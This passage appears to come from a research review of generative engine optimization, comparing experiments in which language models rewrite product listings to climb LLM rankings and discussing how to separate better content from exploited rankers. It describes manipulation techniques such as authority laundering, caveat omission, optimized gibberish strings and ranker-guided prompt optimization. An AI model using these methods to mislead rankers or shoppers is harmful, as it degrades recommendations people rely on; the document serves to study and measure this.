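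Results also varied widely between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker, the composite gained 0.25 NRG on Ragroll and moved 37% of those targets into first place. On STSData it gained 0.05 and moved none of the 30 targets into first place. On the 40 targets of the LLM Rank Optimizer set, the average target fell by 0.04.

LLM Guidance shows why it helps to report more than one measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, LLM Guidance and quotations each moved 15% of targets into first place, but LLM Guidance had a lower average gain (0.079 against 0.105). Its effects must have been more uneven, with some large rises and more falls or smaller gains elsewhere. One cause may be missing targets, which the scoring places below last. The ranker left the target out of its list in 6.3% of runs with LLM Guidance, compared with 3.6% for the original lists. Nimase and colleagues suggest that the longer description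 may be the reason.

### Do the styles add up?

If each style had its own separate effect, a rewrite that combined several should gain about as much as the single-style gains added together. For two styles *A* and *B*, the test is

> *I*(*A*, *B*) = *G*(*A* and *B* together) − *G*(*A* alone) − *G*(*B* alone)

where *G* is the average rank gain. If *I* is zero, the styles add up. If it is negative, they overlap. Suppose a confident tone lifts a kettle by one place, an added statistic also lifts it by one place, and a rewrite with both lifts it by 1.2 places. Then *I* is −0.8, and the second style has added only a fifth of a place to the first.

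At first sight, the effects of the single styles seem to overlap heavily in the mixed-list results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the four strongest styles are quotations (0.105), citations (0.098), statistics (0.090) and authoritative tone (0.083). Their effects add up to 0.376, but the composite reached only 0.125, about a third of that.

However, this comparison is valid only if the composite contains those four styles. Puerto and colleagues count seven earlier styles in the composite, and their results include an eighth, technical terms, but the published prompt covers fewer styles than either count. It includes only one of the four styles in this sum, an authoritative tone. Nimase and colleagues also describe the composite as combining all the styles, but they took their prompts from Puerto and colleagues' released code. If that code matches the published prompt, three of the four styles in the sum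 of 0.376 were never part of the composite.

A fairer sum uses authoritative tone, fluency and simple language, the single styles closest to the actual prompt. The table gives both sums in NRG for each ranker. The middle column is rounded because the published figures for the weaker styles have only two decimal places.

| Ranker | Four strongest single styles, added | Authoritative tone, fluency and simple language, added | Composite |
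|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.376 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.468 | 0.09 | 0.104 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.279 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.237 | 0.05 | 0.082 |

On this comparison, the composite's gain was larger than the sum of the single-style gains on all four rankers, and more than twice that sum on Mistral-7B. The surplus could come from the prompt's request for structure, which Nimase and colleagues did not test as a separate style. It could also come from the instruction to make the reader believe the text is more valuable than other sources, or from an interaction between the styles. The published data are not enough to separate these explanations.

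The first column has two other problems. First, each single-style gain includes any effect of having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the description at all, so adding four gains counts that effect four times. The effect is probably small in these lists, since rewriting for fluency alone gained almost nothing. Second, the average NRG cannot exceed about 0.5 when targets start evenly spread over a list. The sum for Mistral-7B is 0.594, which is more than a single rewrite combining all four styles could have gained on that ranker.

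A direct test would rewrite the same descriptions in each style alone, in each pair of styles and in all of them together, with the same wording for each style. None of the three experiments did this. For now, a seller has some reason to expect a larger gain from the composite prompt than from a confident tone alone, but it is unknown how much a rewrite would gain from adding quotations and references to the composite.

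### Asking for a better rank in one sentence

Most sellers will paste a description into a chatbot and ask for something that ranks better, rather than study a list of styles. Bagga and colleagues set out to measure this behaviour with their one-sentence request. The table shows the average number of places gained for each pair of rewriter and ranker, with standard errors between 0.04 and 0.08.

| Rewriter | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Mean |
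|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 | −0.36 |

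Whether the request works depends on the rewriter. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick raised the target's position on every ranker. Rewrites by GPT-4o-mini lowered it on every ranker, although the drop with Llama 4 Maverick as the ranker is only one standard error from zero. A seller who kept the same request but switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 would gain about 0.9 places on average.

The rankers differ almost as much. Averaged over the seven rewriters, targets rose by 0.64 places on Llama 4 Maverick and 0.34 on DeepSeek V3.2, but the averages for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rewrites raised targets by more than one place on Llama 4 Maverick and lowered them by a fifth of a place on GPT-5. Sellers usually don't know which model a shopping service runs, so they can't tell which of these results applies to them.

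A preference for text in their own style may affect some models' rankings, but it can't account for the whole pattern in the table. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each ranked their own rewrites highest, while the other three rankers each favored another model's. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, raised GPT-5's rewrites by 0.87 places and its own by only 0.30.

### Rules of thumb

The fifteen longer prompts mostly made things worse. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, the one-sentence request had averaged −0.03 places over the five rankers. Only four of the longer prompts matched or beat it:

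- imitating the format of a language model's output (0.14)
- adding a list of frequently asked questions (0.05)
- stressing the product's advantages over rivals (0.03)
- using headings and bullets (0.02)

The other 11 prompts did worse. Of the 75 prompt-ranker averages, 60 were negative. Eight of the 15 positive averages came from Llama 4 Maverick. With GPT-5 as the ranker, all 15 prompts lowered the target's ranking on average.

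Four of these prompts are versions of styles from the earlier experiments. On average, all four lowered the listing's position: technical terms by 0.16 places, fluency by 0.19, unique words by 0.27 and an authoritative tone by 0.64. The authoritative tone did worst on GPT-5, where the listing fell 1.40 places. The average drop was larger for inserting foreign expressions (1.66 places), using an advertising style (1.82) and turning the listing into a short story (4.36). Bagga and colleagues included the story prompt as a control that they expected to do badly, and its result confirms that their measure can detect a large effect.

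The failure of these prompts may partly reflect the choice of rewriter. GPT-4.1 was the second-weakest of the seven rewriters in the one-sentence test, and Bagga and colleagues did not repeat all fifteen prompts with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model might follow an instruction such as "emphasize quality" without losing useful detail. Optimizing the prompts automatically also made up much of the shortfall, so the poor results do not apply to every possible instruction.

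### Length and layout

For the one-sentence request, Bagga and colleagues found that adding length to a description had almost no correlation with its rank gain, and that using a bulleted list explained little of the variation in gains. They take this as a sign that the improvement does not simply come from longer or more structured descriptions.

Extra length does not seem to improve a listing's rank by itself, but cutting a listing to one sentence lowered its rank by 1.49 places on average, presumably because the short version left out facts that the shopper had asked about.

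The finding about bullets is weaker than it sounds because individual targets moved up and down so much, with a standard deviation of about three places. If half the rewrites used bullets and each gained 0.3 places from them, the effect would be large by the standards of this experiment but would explain only about 0.2% of the variation. The prompt for headings and bullets provides more direct evidence. It beat the one-sentence request by about 0.05 places, too little to distinguish from noise.

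### Why the experiments disagree

The ranker is the easiest factor to isolate, because Nimase and colleagues gave all four of their language models the same texts. The composite gained 3.4 times as much on Mistral-7B as on GPT-4o-mini. The order of the methods was much more stable than the size of their effects. The rank correlation between pairs of rankers was 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the methods had the same order on both. These correlations cover 15 methods, including some that are not stylistic rewrites. A seller could therefore use one of these models to guess which method would work best on another, but not how well it would work.

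The ranker can't be the whole explanation, though. In two of the experiments, GPT-4o-mini did both the rewriting and the ranking, and the composite rewrite gained 0.18 places in one and about 0.7 in the other. The rewriter, ranker and prompt were nearly the same, so most of this fourfold gap must come from differences in the lists, queries and scoring.

The effect of the lists is easier to see in the 60 targets that Nimase and colleagues drew from Puerto and colleagues' collection. There, with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker, the composite gained 0.18 NRG, or about 1.6 places. In the original retail test, with GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, it had gained 0.18 places. The ranker had changed, but the task was also much vaguer. Originally, all the products in a list were at least somewhat relevant to one shopper's query. In the new version, the list was a sample of ten items from the whole domain, and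 the request was only for "a product" or "a book", which gave no basis for preferring one item to another.

Long requests should make rewrites less effective. One shopper in Bagga and colleagues' data wants an alarm clock with a different alarm time for each day of the week, and would also like it to project the time on the wall. An honest rewrite can make a feature easier to notice but can't add it, so a smoother description of a clock that lacks the feature should not help much. This probably explains some of the small effects in that experiment, although nobody has tested the same rewrites with both short and long requests to measure how much.

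The original texts also differed in how much a rewrite could improve them. Two of the five datasets in the mixed lists, Ragroll and RewriteToRank, use shortened descriptions, with a maximum of 200 characters in RewriteToRank. If a rewriter expands one of these descriptions, it may look much fuller than its nine unedited rivals. Both datasets were among those on which the composite did best. The Amazon listings that Bagga and colleagues used had titles, feature bullets and descriptions. Professional sellers had already written them to attract buyers, so rewriting could improve them less.

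Scoring also accounts for part of the difference. In the retail test, the ranker named only five of the ten products, so a rise from ninth place to seventh would not be recorded. The other two experiments used full rankings, which include every such move. This probably helps explain why so many retail targets seemed not to move.

The choice of rewriter matters most when the prompt leaves it a lot of freedom. Nimase and colleagues repeated three methods with Qwen2.5-14B as the rewriter instead of GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker, the authoritative style's NRG hardly changed, going from 0.083 to 0.093, and the composite's fell a little, from 0.125 to 0.108. With Mistral-7B as the ranker, the composite's fell much further, from 0.279 to 0.165. LLM Guidance, which asks the rewriter to write a new summary, lost more than half its gain on Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen2.5-14B was also the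 ranker, LLM Guidance went from a gain of 0.085 to a loss of 0.027. The composite's best published result therefore depends on using GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter and Mistral-7B as the ranker.

GPT-4o-mini was the rewriter in two of the negative results. Its rewrites lowered the ranking of Amazon listings on all five rankers in the one-sentence test, and under all ten methods when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the ranker. Both experiments used full retail listings. A small, inexpensive model may lose details when it rewrites a long text, and a more capable ranker may use those details to rank listings. If so, some of the evidence that stylistic rewriting does not work reflects a weak rewriter. Nobody has yet compared the facts in the original and rewritten listings.

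The instructions to the ranker differ too, which may explain the reversal for the authoritative style. Bagga and colleagues warned their rankers against manipulative descriptions, while Nimase and colleagues did not. A ranker could easily apply such a warning to confident, unsupported claims. Authoritative rewrites gained about 0.7 places on Llama-3.1-8B without the warning and lost 1.40 on GPT-5 with it. The two tests also used different rankers, rewriters and listings, so the warning is only one possible cause.

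Newer rankers were not consistently more resistant to stylistic rewriting. GPT-5's rankings were hard to change, but those of Llama 4 Maverick, from the same year, were the easiest to change of the five models. In the mixed lists, GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, was the most resistant of the four. The newest rankers in these experiments date from 2025, and developers have since released successors. Because models of the same age varied so much, the results give little basis for predicting how these successors would respond.

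## How can better content be told from an exploited ranker?

A rank gain doesn't show why the item rose. The rewrite may have added a useful fact, or it may only sound more confident. To tell these apart, researchers have to define "quality" and then measure it without relying on the ranker.

### Three meanings of quality

Quality can mean how well the text reads, how much true and relevant information it gives, or how well the item it describes serves the user. A rewrite can change the first two but not the third, because a toaster works the same way however the seller describes it. The distinction between the second and third meanings matters most for products. For a web page that answers a question, the two nearly coincide, since the text is most of what the user gets.

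One shopper in Bagga and colleagues' collection wants a solid toaster that won't ruin the toast or throw it onto the floor. A nice design would be a plus, and the shopper won't pay $100 for something that isn't noticeably better than a cheap model. Suppose that two invented toasters compete for this request, each costing $70:

> Toaster A has two slots, full-height elements on both sides, a damped carriage and a steel case. Toaster B has two slots, six settings, a spring carriage and an enamel case in four colours.

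Toaster A browns the whole slice and lifts it gently, which is what the full-height elements and the damped carriage are for. Toaster B looks nicer, but it browns less evenly and sometimes throws a slice out. A suits this shopper better, and a ranker that understands the technical terms puts it first. B's seller then pays for a truthful rewrite:

> **Toaster B:** This two-slot toaster comes in four enamel colours. Its six browning settings range from pale to dark, and a spring lifts the toast when it's done.

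Every statement is true, and the rewrite hides nothing that the original disclosed. The text reads better and explains what the settings do. If the ranker now moves B to first place, B's text has improved and the ranking has got worse. A's seller can respond in the same way:

> Toaster A is a steel two-slot toaster. Its heating elements cover the full height of both sides, so the whole slice browns evenly. The toast rises slowly instead of jumping out.

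Now that both descriptions are clear, the ranker may put A first again. Although nobody lied, the earlier ranking was wrong because only one seller had explained the product.

### Quality gains, exploitation and mixed cases

A quality gain is a rise in rank because the text now gives the user more true, relevant or usable information. Exploitation is a rise in rank even though the text informs the user no better, or misleads them. Both definitions are about the text, so toaster B's rise can be a quality gain even though it gave the shopper a worse first recommendation.

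The word "because" makes the first definition hard to apply. Suppose a rewrite adds a true fact and adopts a confident tone, and the item climbs from eighth place to third. If the fact alone takes it to sixth, the fact accounts for two of the five places and the tone for the other three. If the tone alone takes it to third, the fact may have contributed nothing. In that case the text improved but the item rose for another reason, and neither definition fits well. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by ranking each version separately.

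Some edits are hard to classify even when their effect on rank is clear:

| Edit to a description | What makes it a mixed case |
|---|---|
| States a true fact for the first time, such as a removable crumb tray | It helps the reader, but rival toasters may have the same tray and not mention it |
| Turns "browns fairly evenly" into "browns perfectly evenly" | The wording is smoother, but the claim is stronger and may be false |
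| Adds a real citation that does not support the sentence | The source exists, but the reader gets a false idea of the evidence |
| Adds a true design award | The shopper asked about toast |
| Drops a warning | Every remaining sentence is true |
| Presents the seller's page as an independent buying guide | The facts may be right, but the page misrepresents who wrote it |

The last three rows match three categories in the shopping-recommendation test suite in *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026): relevance flooding, caveat omission and authority laundering. The paper also counts "salience manipulation" as an attack, which includes emphatic headings and question-and-answer passages. Bagga and colleagues, however, tested headings and question lists as ordinary copywriting advice. Layout alone doesn't settle whether an edit is better content or exploitation, because a heading emphasising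 the gentle lift helps this shopper, while one emphasising the colours mostly helps the seller.

### Holding the facts fixed

One test is to change the style of a text while keeping its facts the same. If its rank changes, the ranker must be responding to presentation. That alone doesn't show exploitation, because clear presentation can also help the reader.

It is also hard to confirm that a rewrite kept the facts the same. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), a paper on optimizing against competitors, describes prompts that forbid unverifiable numbers and invented quotations or sources. It leaves optimization under a faithfulness constraint to future work, so someone still has to check the rewriter's output.

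Automatic checks can miss important changes. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) measures faithfulness by the similarity between the original and the edited text. One of its three measures is Jaccard similarity, which in its usual form divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The outside gets hot" and "the outside never gets hot" share four of five words and score 0.8, although the second reverses a safety warning. "Its casing heats up" keeps the warning but scores 0 against the first phrase. Of the other two measures, one weights words by their rarity and the other compares numerical representations of meaning. The latter handles paraphrases better, but a high score still doesn't prove that the edited text kept every claim.

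A truthful-rewrite control compares a misleading rewrite with an honest one in the same format. In SafeGEO, Wen and colleagues wrote each seller's page to a template of ten lines, each with a set purpose. An attack changes only the lines that carry the manipulation, while the control keeps the supported claims and the caveat that matters to the decision. The average length of the source material was nearly the same, 3,905 words with the control and 3,925 with the attacks. If the attack ranks higher than the control, layout and length are unlikely to explain the difference.

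Both versions use the same template, so comparing them can't show whether the template itself gives the product an unfair advantage. To test that, Wen and colleagues also ranked the unrewritten source. Their design suits deliberate deception better than everyday polishing, where a single sentence may clarify one fact and exaggerate another. None of the three stylistic experiments in the previous section included a truthful control in the same format as its persuasive rewrites, so their gains combine the effects of clearer presentation and stronger claims.

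Added statistics and citations need a separate check. For each new claim, a checker has to find the source and confirm that it supports the claim and that the evidence concerns this product. Checking only that the source exists would miss the case in the third row of the table above. Citations that don't support their claims are common in the answers that search services write. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four such services in which only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

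Such a check can prove that a rewrite misleads, but not that the ranker rewarded the false part. Finding no false claims also doesn't prove that the rewrite deserved its higher rank, because a seller can choose one flattering statistic from ten accurate ones.

### Scoring the item behind the text

None of these checks would find a problem with the toaster rankings, because every description was true. To detect that error, a researcher has to score the toasters themselves. SafeGEO uses a reference utility, a score hidden from the ranker that measures how well each item meets the user's needs:

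> *U* = α × (share of hard requirements met) + (1 − α) × (weighted preference score) − λ × (penalties)

Here α sets the balance between requirements and preferences, and λ scales the penalties for problems such as conflicting evidence or safety concerns. An item that meets every hard requirement always ranks above one that doesn't. Within each group, items with a higher *U* rank higher.

Take a price under $100 as the shopper's only hard requirement, which both toasters meet. With α at 0.5, no penalties and some invented preference scores, the calculation is:

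| | Even browning (weight 0.5) | Gentle lift (weight 0.3) | Looks (weight 0.2) | Weighted score | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Toaster B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.815 |

B's rewrite therefore lowers the utility of the first recommendation from 0.90 to 0.815. But whether the rewrite causes harm depends on the weights. For a shopper who weights looks at 0.6, browning at 0.25 and lift at 0.15, A scores 0.80 and B about 0.88, so B belongs first. In SafeGEO, GPT-5.5 inferred the requirements, preferences and weights from each request, and an independent human audit covered 60 of the 600 cases. If GPT-5.5 inferred these incorrectly, a correct ranking could look harmful.

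Wen and colleagues call a promotion harmful if the item rises and either fails a hard requirement or has a lower utility than the best item. This rule would count it as harmful if the second-best of ten toasters rose from fifth place to second, where it belongs. Their other measures avoid this problem. One is how often the top recommendation breaks a hard requirement. Another adds up the utilities of the first five items, giving less weight to lower places, and compares the total with that of the ideal order. In the simplest version of this score, swapping A and B in a list of two lowers it only from 1 to 0.98, because B is nearly as good as A. Using these measures, Wen and colleagues show that misleading rewrites can promote products that a shopper should avoid.

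### Rewriting every candidate

If a target rises in the ranking when only its own text changes, a researcher can rewrite every competitor's text in the same way and rank the list again. In the toaster example, this undid the harm. If the gain disappears, it probably came from the contrast between one polished text and several plain ones. If it remains, the original wording may have hidden a real strength.

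It could also mean that the rewriter helped some sellers more than others. The rewriter can invent more when the original description has little detail, and a confident style may suit a product whose listing never mentioned its weaknesses. Rewriting every description the same way also doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. If all ten descriptions now call their product "the ultimate choice", the ranking may match the original, but shoppers have ten less reliable descriptions.

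### Comparing different kinds of ranker

Nimase and colleagues also ranked the edited texts with a cross-encoder, which scores each text's relevance separately. The table shows the lowest and highest normalized rank gains from their four language models, along with the cross-encoder's.

| Method | Four language models | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 to 0.146 | 0.288 |
| Composite | 0.082 to 0.279 | 0.122 |
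| Authoritative tone | 0.048 to 0.096 | 0.051 |
| Citations | 0.070 to 0.172 | 0.004 |
| Statistics | 0.048 to 0.149 | −0.029 |
| Quotations | 0.071 to 0.177 | −0.103 |
| StealthRank (optimized string) | 0.005 to 0.034 | 0.115 |

Citations, statistics and quotations did not improve rankings on the cross-encoder, a model built to judge relevance, but that may not mean they exploit language models. StealthRank's strings (last row) are partly gibberish, yet they did better on the cross-encoder than on any of the language models. Nimase and colleagues suggest that the strings repeat product words and so resemble the query more closely. They give a similar explanation for LLM Guidance, whose summary restates the type of product.

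The cross-encoder seems to reward a close match with the query, which isn't the same as usefulness. When the whole query is "I am looking for a blender", an accurate statistic about noise doesn't improve the match but might help a buyer. Nimase and colleagues don't treat the cross-encoder's scores as true relevance, and they leave it to human judgment whether these edits make a text more relevant to a reader. Disagreement between rankers shows that a gain depends on the kind of model, but agreement is only weak evidence of quality because two rankers can share a weakness.

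### Why no judge is neutral

Human readers can judge whether a rewrite is clearer, which no ranking experiment measures directly. But as the kettle example showed, they can't spot a missing warning without the original text, and even with both versions they need product data to check accuracy. To test whether a rewrite helps people choose, a researcher could give one group the original list and another the edited list, then compare how well each group's choices meet their stated needs.

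Such studies are slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) warn in *CHASE* that these judges can favour a text because of its position or length, or because the same model wrote it. Martinez also warns of circular reasoning, a risk that is greatest when one model writes the text, produces the answer and scores the result. A model biased towards confident lists will write them, rank them first and then rate them as improvements. This concern applies to Bagga and colleagues' claim that rank gains reflect real improvement, because the claim relies partly on the ranking models' own flags for suspicious text.

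A scoring rule can also favor references. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, the AutoGEO paper, scores usefulness separately from visibility, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One component of usefulness, citation recall, is the share of factual claims that have at least one citation. Adding citations can raise recall whether or not they are sound, so the paper also measures citation precision. Both measures apply to the search engine's answer, so they don't show whether the rewritten page became more informative.

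People aren't neutral judges either, because a source's apparent credibility affects whether they accept its message. SafeGEO's categories for false authority and padded evidence draw on persuasion research from as early as 1951 that found this effect. Martinez counts scientific references among the cues that people use to judge credibility, but the language models that Wan, Wallace and Klein tested largely ignored such references. A human panel and a model may therefore disagree about a well-referenced page even if neither has checked the references.

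Gao and colleagues reduce some of these biases by using models from three different developers. In their simulation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks documents, GPT-5.4-mini rewrites them to adopt features of the top-ranked ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores their accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. After 20 rounds, average quality had barely changed in several domains and had risen in retail. But in all six domains, a document's similarity to the top-ranked ones had become a weaker predictor of its quality.

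The correlation was already weak. In retail, it fell from 0.110 to 0.063, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the rewriter targeted randomly chosen features instead, it changed by only 0.001, so repeated rewriting alone doesn't explain the fall. The features that define a winner also changed between rounds, so part of the decline may come from the change in target rather than from changes in the texts.

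The division of roles removes the most direct form of self-preference but leaves any preference that the three models share. Averaging the three scores can also hide a trade-off, since a document that gains a point for completeness and loses one for accuracy keeps the same average.

Martinez also recommends hiding from the judge which version is the rewrite, randomizing the order of the versions, checking a sample against human ratings, and keeping at least one measure that needs no judge. He asks researchers to report the types of error as well as overall agreement. If 90 of 100 rewrites are honest, a judge that approves all of them agrees with the truth 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 dishonest ones.

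Small samples add more uncertainty. *From Experience to Skill* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with human experts on 81.5% of 50 pairs of answers. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to just over 90%. The paper calls the judge an approximation and recommends human audits where the stakes are high.

### Quality in older search research

Researchers studying conventional search faced the same problem before language models ranked results. They call an edit "ranking-incentivized" if an author makes it to move a document up in the results, and they held that such an edit does not necessarily lower the document's quality.

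Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, considered an edit legitimate if it maintained quality. They named three aims: a higher rank, unchanged quality and faithfulness to the original information. Their program replaced one short passage of a document with a passage from a higher-ranked rival. To train it, they gave each possible swap a score from 0 to 4 for promotion (*r*) and another for coherence (*c*), meaning how well the new passage fitted its surroundings. They combined the two with a weighted harmonic mean, which with equal weights is approximately:

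> *l* = 2*rc* / (*r* + *c*)

A swap that scores 4 for promotion and 1 for coherence gets 1.6 overall, and one that scores 0 for coherence gets 0, however much it would help the rank. The program competed in live contests on 15 queries, each against two students who earned course credit for high ranks. It gained more places than the students, and only the students' edits made the documents less relevant.

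This is good evidence that an author can gain rank without writing worse prose. It is weaker evidence that the text stays true, because the program did not directly optimize faithfulness and coherence was only a proxy for quality. For example, if toaster B's description borrowed the sentence "the toast rises slowly instead of jumping out" from toaster A's, it would be coherent but false.

Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023), in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations*, note that edits can damage search results while leaving a document well written, so a filter for spam or poor writing will miss them. They built a ranking method that also used information about how each document had changed over time. It worked better than removing the documents that people had marked as low quality, and it still helped after those documents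 were removed. Readability and resistance to manipulation were therefore partly separate problems even in 2023, when people wrote the contest documents.

### Criteria for an honest edit

Martinez proposes judging the edit itself, by four criteria that it must meet together:

- Preserved meaning: the facts and their qualifications remain true.
- Authentic evidence: a reader can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
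- No hidden instructions: the text informs the user and doesn't issue commands to the model.
- Disclosure and fairness: the commercial purpose is clear, and the text doesn't invent faults in competitors.

A rewrite must meet all four criteria, so fluent writing can't compensate for a false statistic. The criteria also avoid most of the problems with biased judges, because a reviewer can check each claim without deciding which version is more appealing. The first criterion still leaves borderline cases, such as the blender jar's "exceptional durability". Annotators face the same difficulty under Wen and colleagues' labelling scheme in *Humanity's Last Choice*.

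The criteria assess the author's conduct, so they can't settle whether the ranking serves the user. Toaster B's rewrite could meet all four and still push toaster A, the better one, into second place. If A's seller had won first place back by inventing a consumer award instead of explaining the damped carriage, the edit would be dishonest but would restore the order that suits the shopper. A platform that enforced the criteria would have to remove the award, and toaster B might then return to the top.

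## What do rewriters learn from a ranker, and does the content improve?

The styles described so far came from people's guesses about what a ranker favors. An author who can query a ranker can instead rewrite some texts, see which ones rise, and change the rewriting instructions accordingly. Bagga and colleagues do this by revising the rewriter's prompt. AutoGEO derives written rules from a search service's answers. FeatGEO, a newer system, plans a page's features before a model writes any of it. Each beat fixed styles in its own tests, but a rewriter guided by feedback learns whatever raises a text's rank, whether that is useful detail or a convincing imitation of it.

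### Revising the prompt from measured rank changes

Bagga and colleagues keep the same rewriter, GPT-4.1, and change only its instructions. They look for the prompt with the highest mean rank gain over many shopping requests and several rankers. The search starts from one of their fifteen rules of thumb and repeats a short loop:

1. The rewriter edits 100 target listings under the current prompt, without seeing the shoppers' requests.
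2. Four rankers (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) rank the lists with the new texts.
3. An optimizer, also GPT-4.1, reads the average rank change on each ranker, along with the earlier prompts and their scores. The rankers carry anonymous labels, to make it harder for the optimizer to favour its own model family.
4. The optimizer writes a new prompt that should help the worst-performing ranker without much harm to the best.

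After 20 batches, the researchers keep the prompt that scored best on 500 separate request-target pairs. The optimizer's instructions include a request for factual accuracy, but its score measures only rank changes, and no step in the loop checks whether the rewritten listings are true.

Optimization improved 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranker. The average over all 75 went from a loss of 0.75 places to a gain of 0.02. Much of that improvement came from prompts that had done very badly before, such as the short-story control, which recovered about four places. Without the story, advertisement, foreign-expression and single-sentence prompts, the average went from a loss of 0.18 places to a gain of 0.08.

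The two best optimized prompts gained 0.29 and 0.26 places, a small improvement over the 0.14 gained by the best rule of thumb. In the earlier one-sentence test, GPT-5 as the rewriter gained 0.56 places without any optimization. A seller using GPT-4.1 would therefore have gained more by switching to GPT-5 than by optimizing the prompt.

### A shared recipe and how far it travels

The fifteen starting prompts had almost nothing in common except an instruction to preserve the facts. Bagga and colleagues scored the prompts by hand on ten features before and after optimization, and found that the optimized prompts had converged on the same instructions. They tell the rewriter to aim for a high ranking, anticipate how shoppers phrase their searches, include keywords and synonyms, and make the text easy to scan. Most kept or added an instruction to stay factual. A numerical comparison of the prompts'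 meanings showed the same convergence, most of it within the first four revisions.

The convergence may reflect the optimizer as much as the rankers. GPT-4.1 wrote all fifteen final prompts, and it would probably recommend headings, bullets and synonyms for search copy regardless of the ranker. The recipe also doesn't determine the result, since the final prompts ranged from a gain of 0.29 places to a loss of 0.42. Repeating the search with another developer's optimizer would help separate the optimizer's influence from the rankers'.

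To test whether the prompts transfer, Bagga and colleagues kept GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the optimization. Across the fifteen prompts and these two rankers, 28 of the 30 averages improved. Most had started well below zero, however, and the optimized prompts still lowered listings by an average of 0.08 places on GPT-5 and 0.14 on Claude. Only four of the fifteen raised listings on GPT-5, by at most 0.11 places. Optimization therefore reliably reduced harm on the held-out rankers but did not reliably raise listings. Five prompts became less effective on Llama 4 Maverick, where some of the original rules of thumb had worked, presumably because the prompts were optimized for all four training rankers at once.

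In one published example, the recipe's rewrite of a phone case listing keeps the warning not to submerge the case and puts its protective features into labelled bullets, which would help the lumber-yard worker who asked for one. Another rewrite, for insoles, expands the original promise of shock absorption on hard surfaces into a claim of less impact on the "feet, knees, and lower back". It also includes a list of related search terms in the product copy, where they are of little use to a buyer.

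Layout alone seems to help somewhat. In the one-sentence test, rewrites with a bulleted list rose 0.23 places more than those without one, after Bagga and colleagues controlled for the rewriter, the ranker and the change in length. This does not prove that the bullets caused the extra rise, but the difference is about as large as the gains from the best optimized prompts.

### Deriving rules from an engine's answers

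AutoGEO, the system in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, works with services that write an answer from five documents. It scores a document's visibility as the sum of three overlapping measures: its share of the words, a share that gives more weight to early sentences, and a combination of the two. For each query, it then takes the two documents whose visibility differs most and passes them through four steps, each carried out by a language model:

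1. An explainer compares the two documents with the answer and describes how they differ.
2. An extractor condenses the explanation into short insights.
3. A merger combines the insights from all the queries into candidate rules. There can be tens of thousands of insights, so it works in batches and then merges the results.
4. A filter removes vague or spurious rules.

The surviving rules are mostly familiar editorial advice, such as covering every key aspect of a topic and explaining causes as well as facts. An explainer can easily give a plausible reason that is not the real one, so the rules need a separate test. When AutoGEO's developers tested them one at a time on Gemini, each rule increased visibility, but the full set increased it more than any single rule.

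There are two ways to use the rules. The simpler version puts them into a prompt for a large model. The cheaper version trains a small one, Qwen3-1.7B, at less than 1% of the running cost. The small model first learns to imitate rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then writes several versions of each document and receives a reward for each:

> *R* = visibility + share of rules followed + agreement with the original

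Each term is standardized within the group of versions before the sum. The agreement term rewards a version for keeping the original's key points and not contradicting them. Training makes a version more likely if its reward is above the group average, in proportion to

> *A* = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A limit on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

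The table shows the combined visibility score, in per cent, when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the answers. Fluency scored highest among the nine fixed styles on all three sets of queries.

| Queries | Unedited | Fluency | Trained small model | Prompted large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 18.3 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 34.1 |
| 2024 GEO query set | 19.4 | 23.7 | 27.1 | 34.9 |
| Research questions | 20.2 | 27.8 | 38.5 | 43.8 |

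The gains are much larger than the rank changes in the shopping experiments, but they measure a page's share of an answer, which can grow without the page moving up any list. The gains were also smaller on other models. On research questions, the prompted version reached 35.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 30.5% with Claude 3 Haiku. All three models are small and date from 2024 and 2025.

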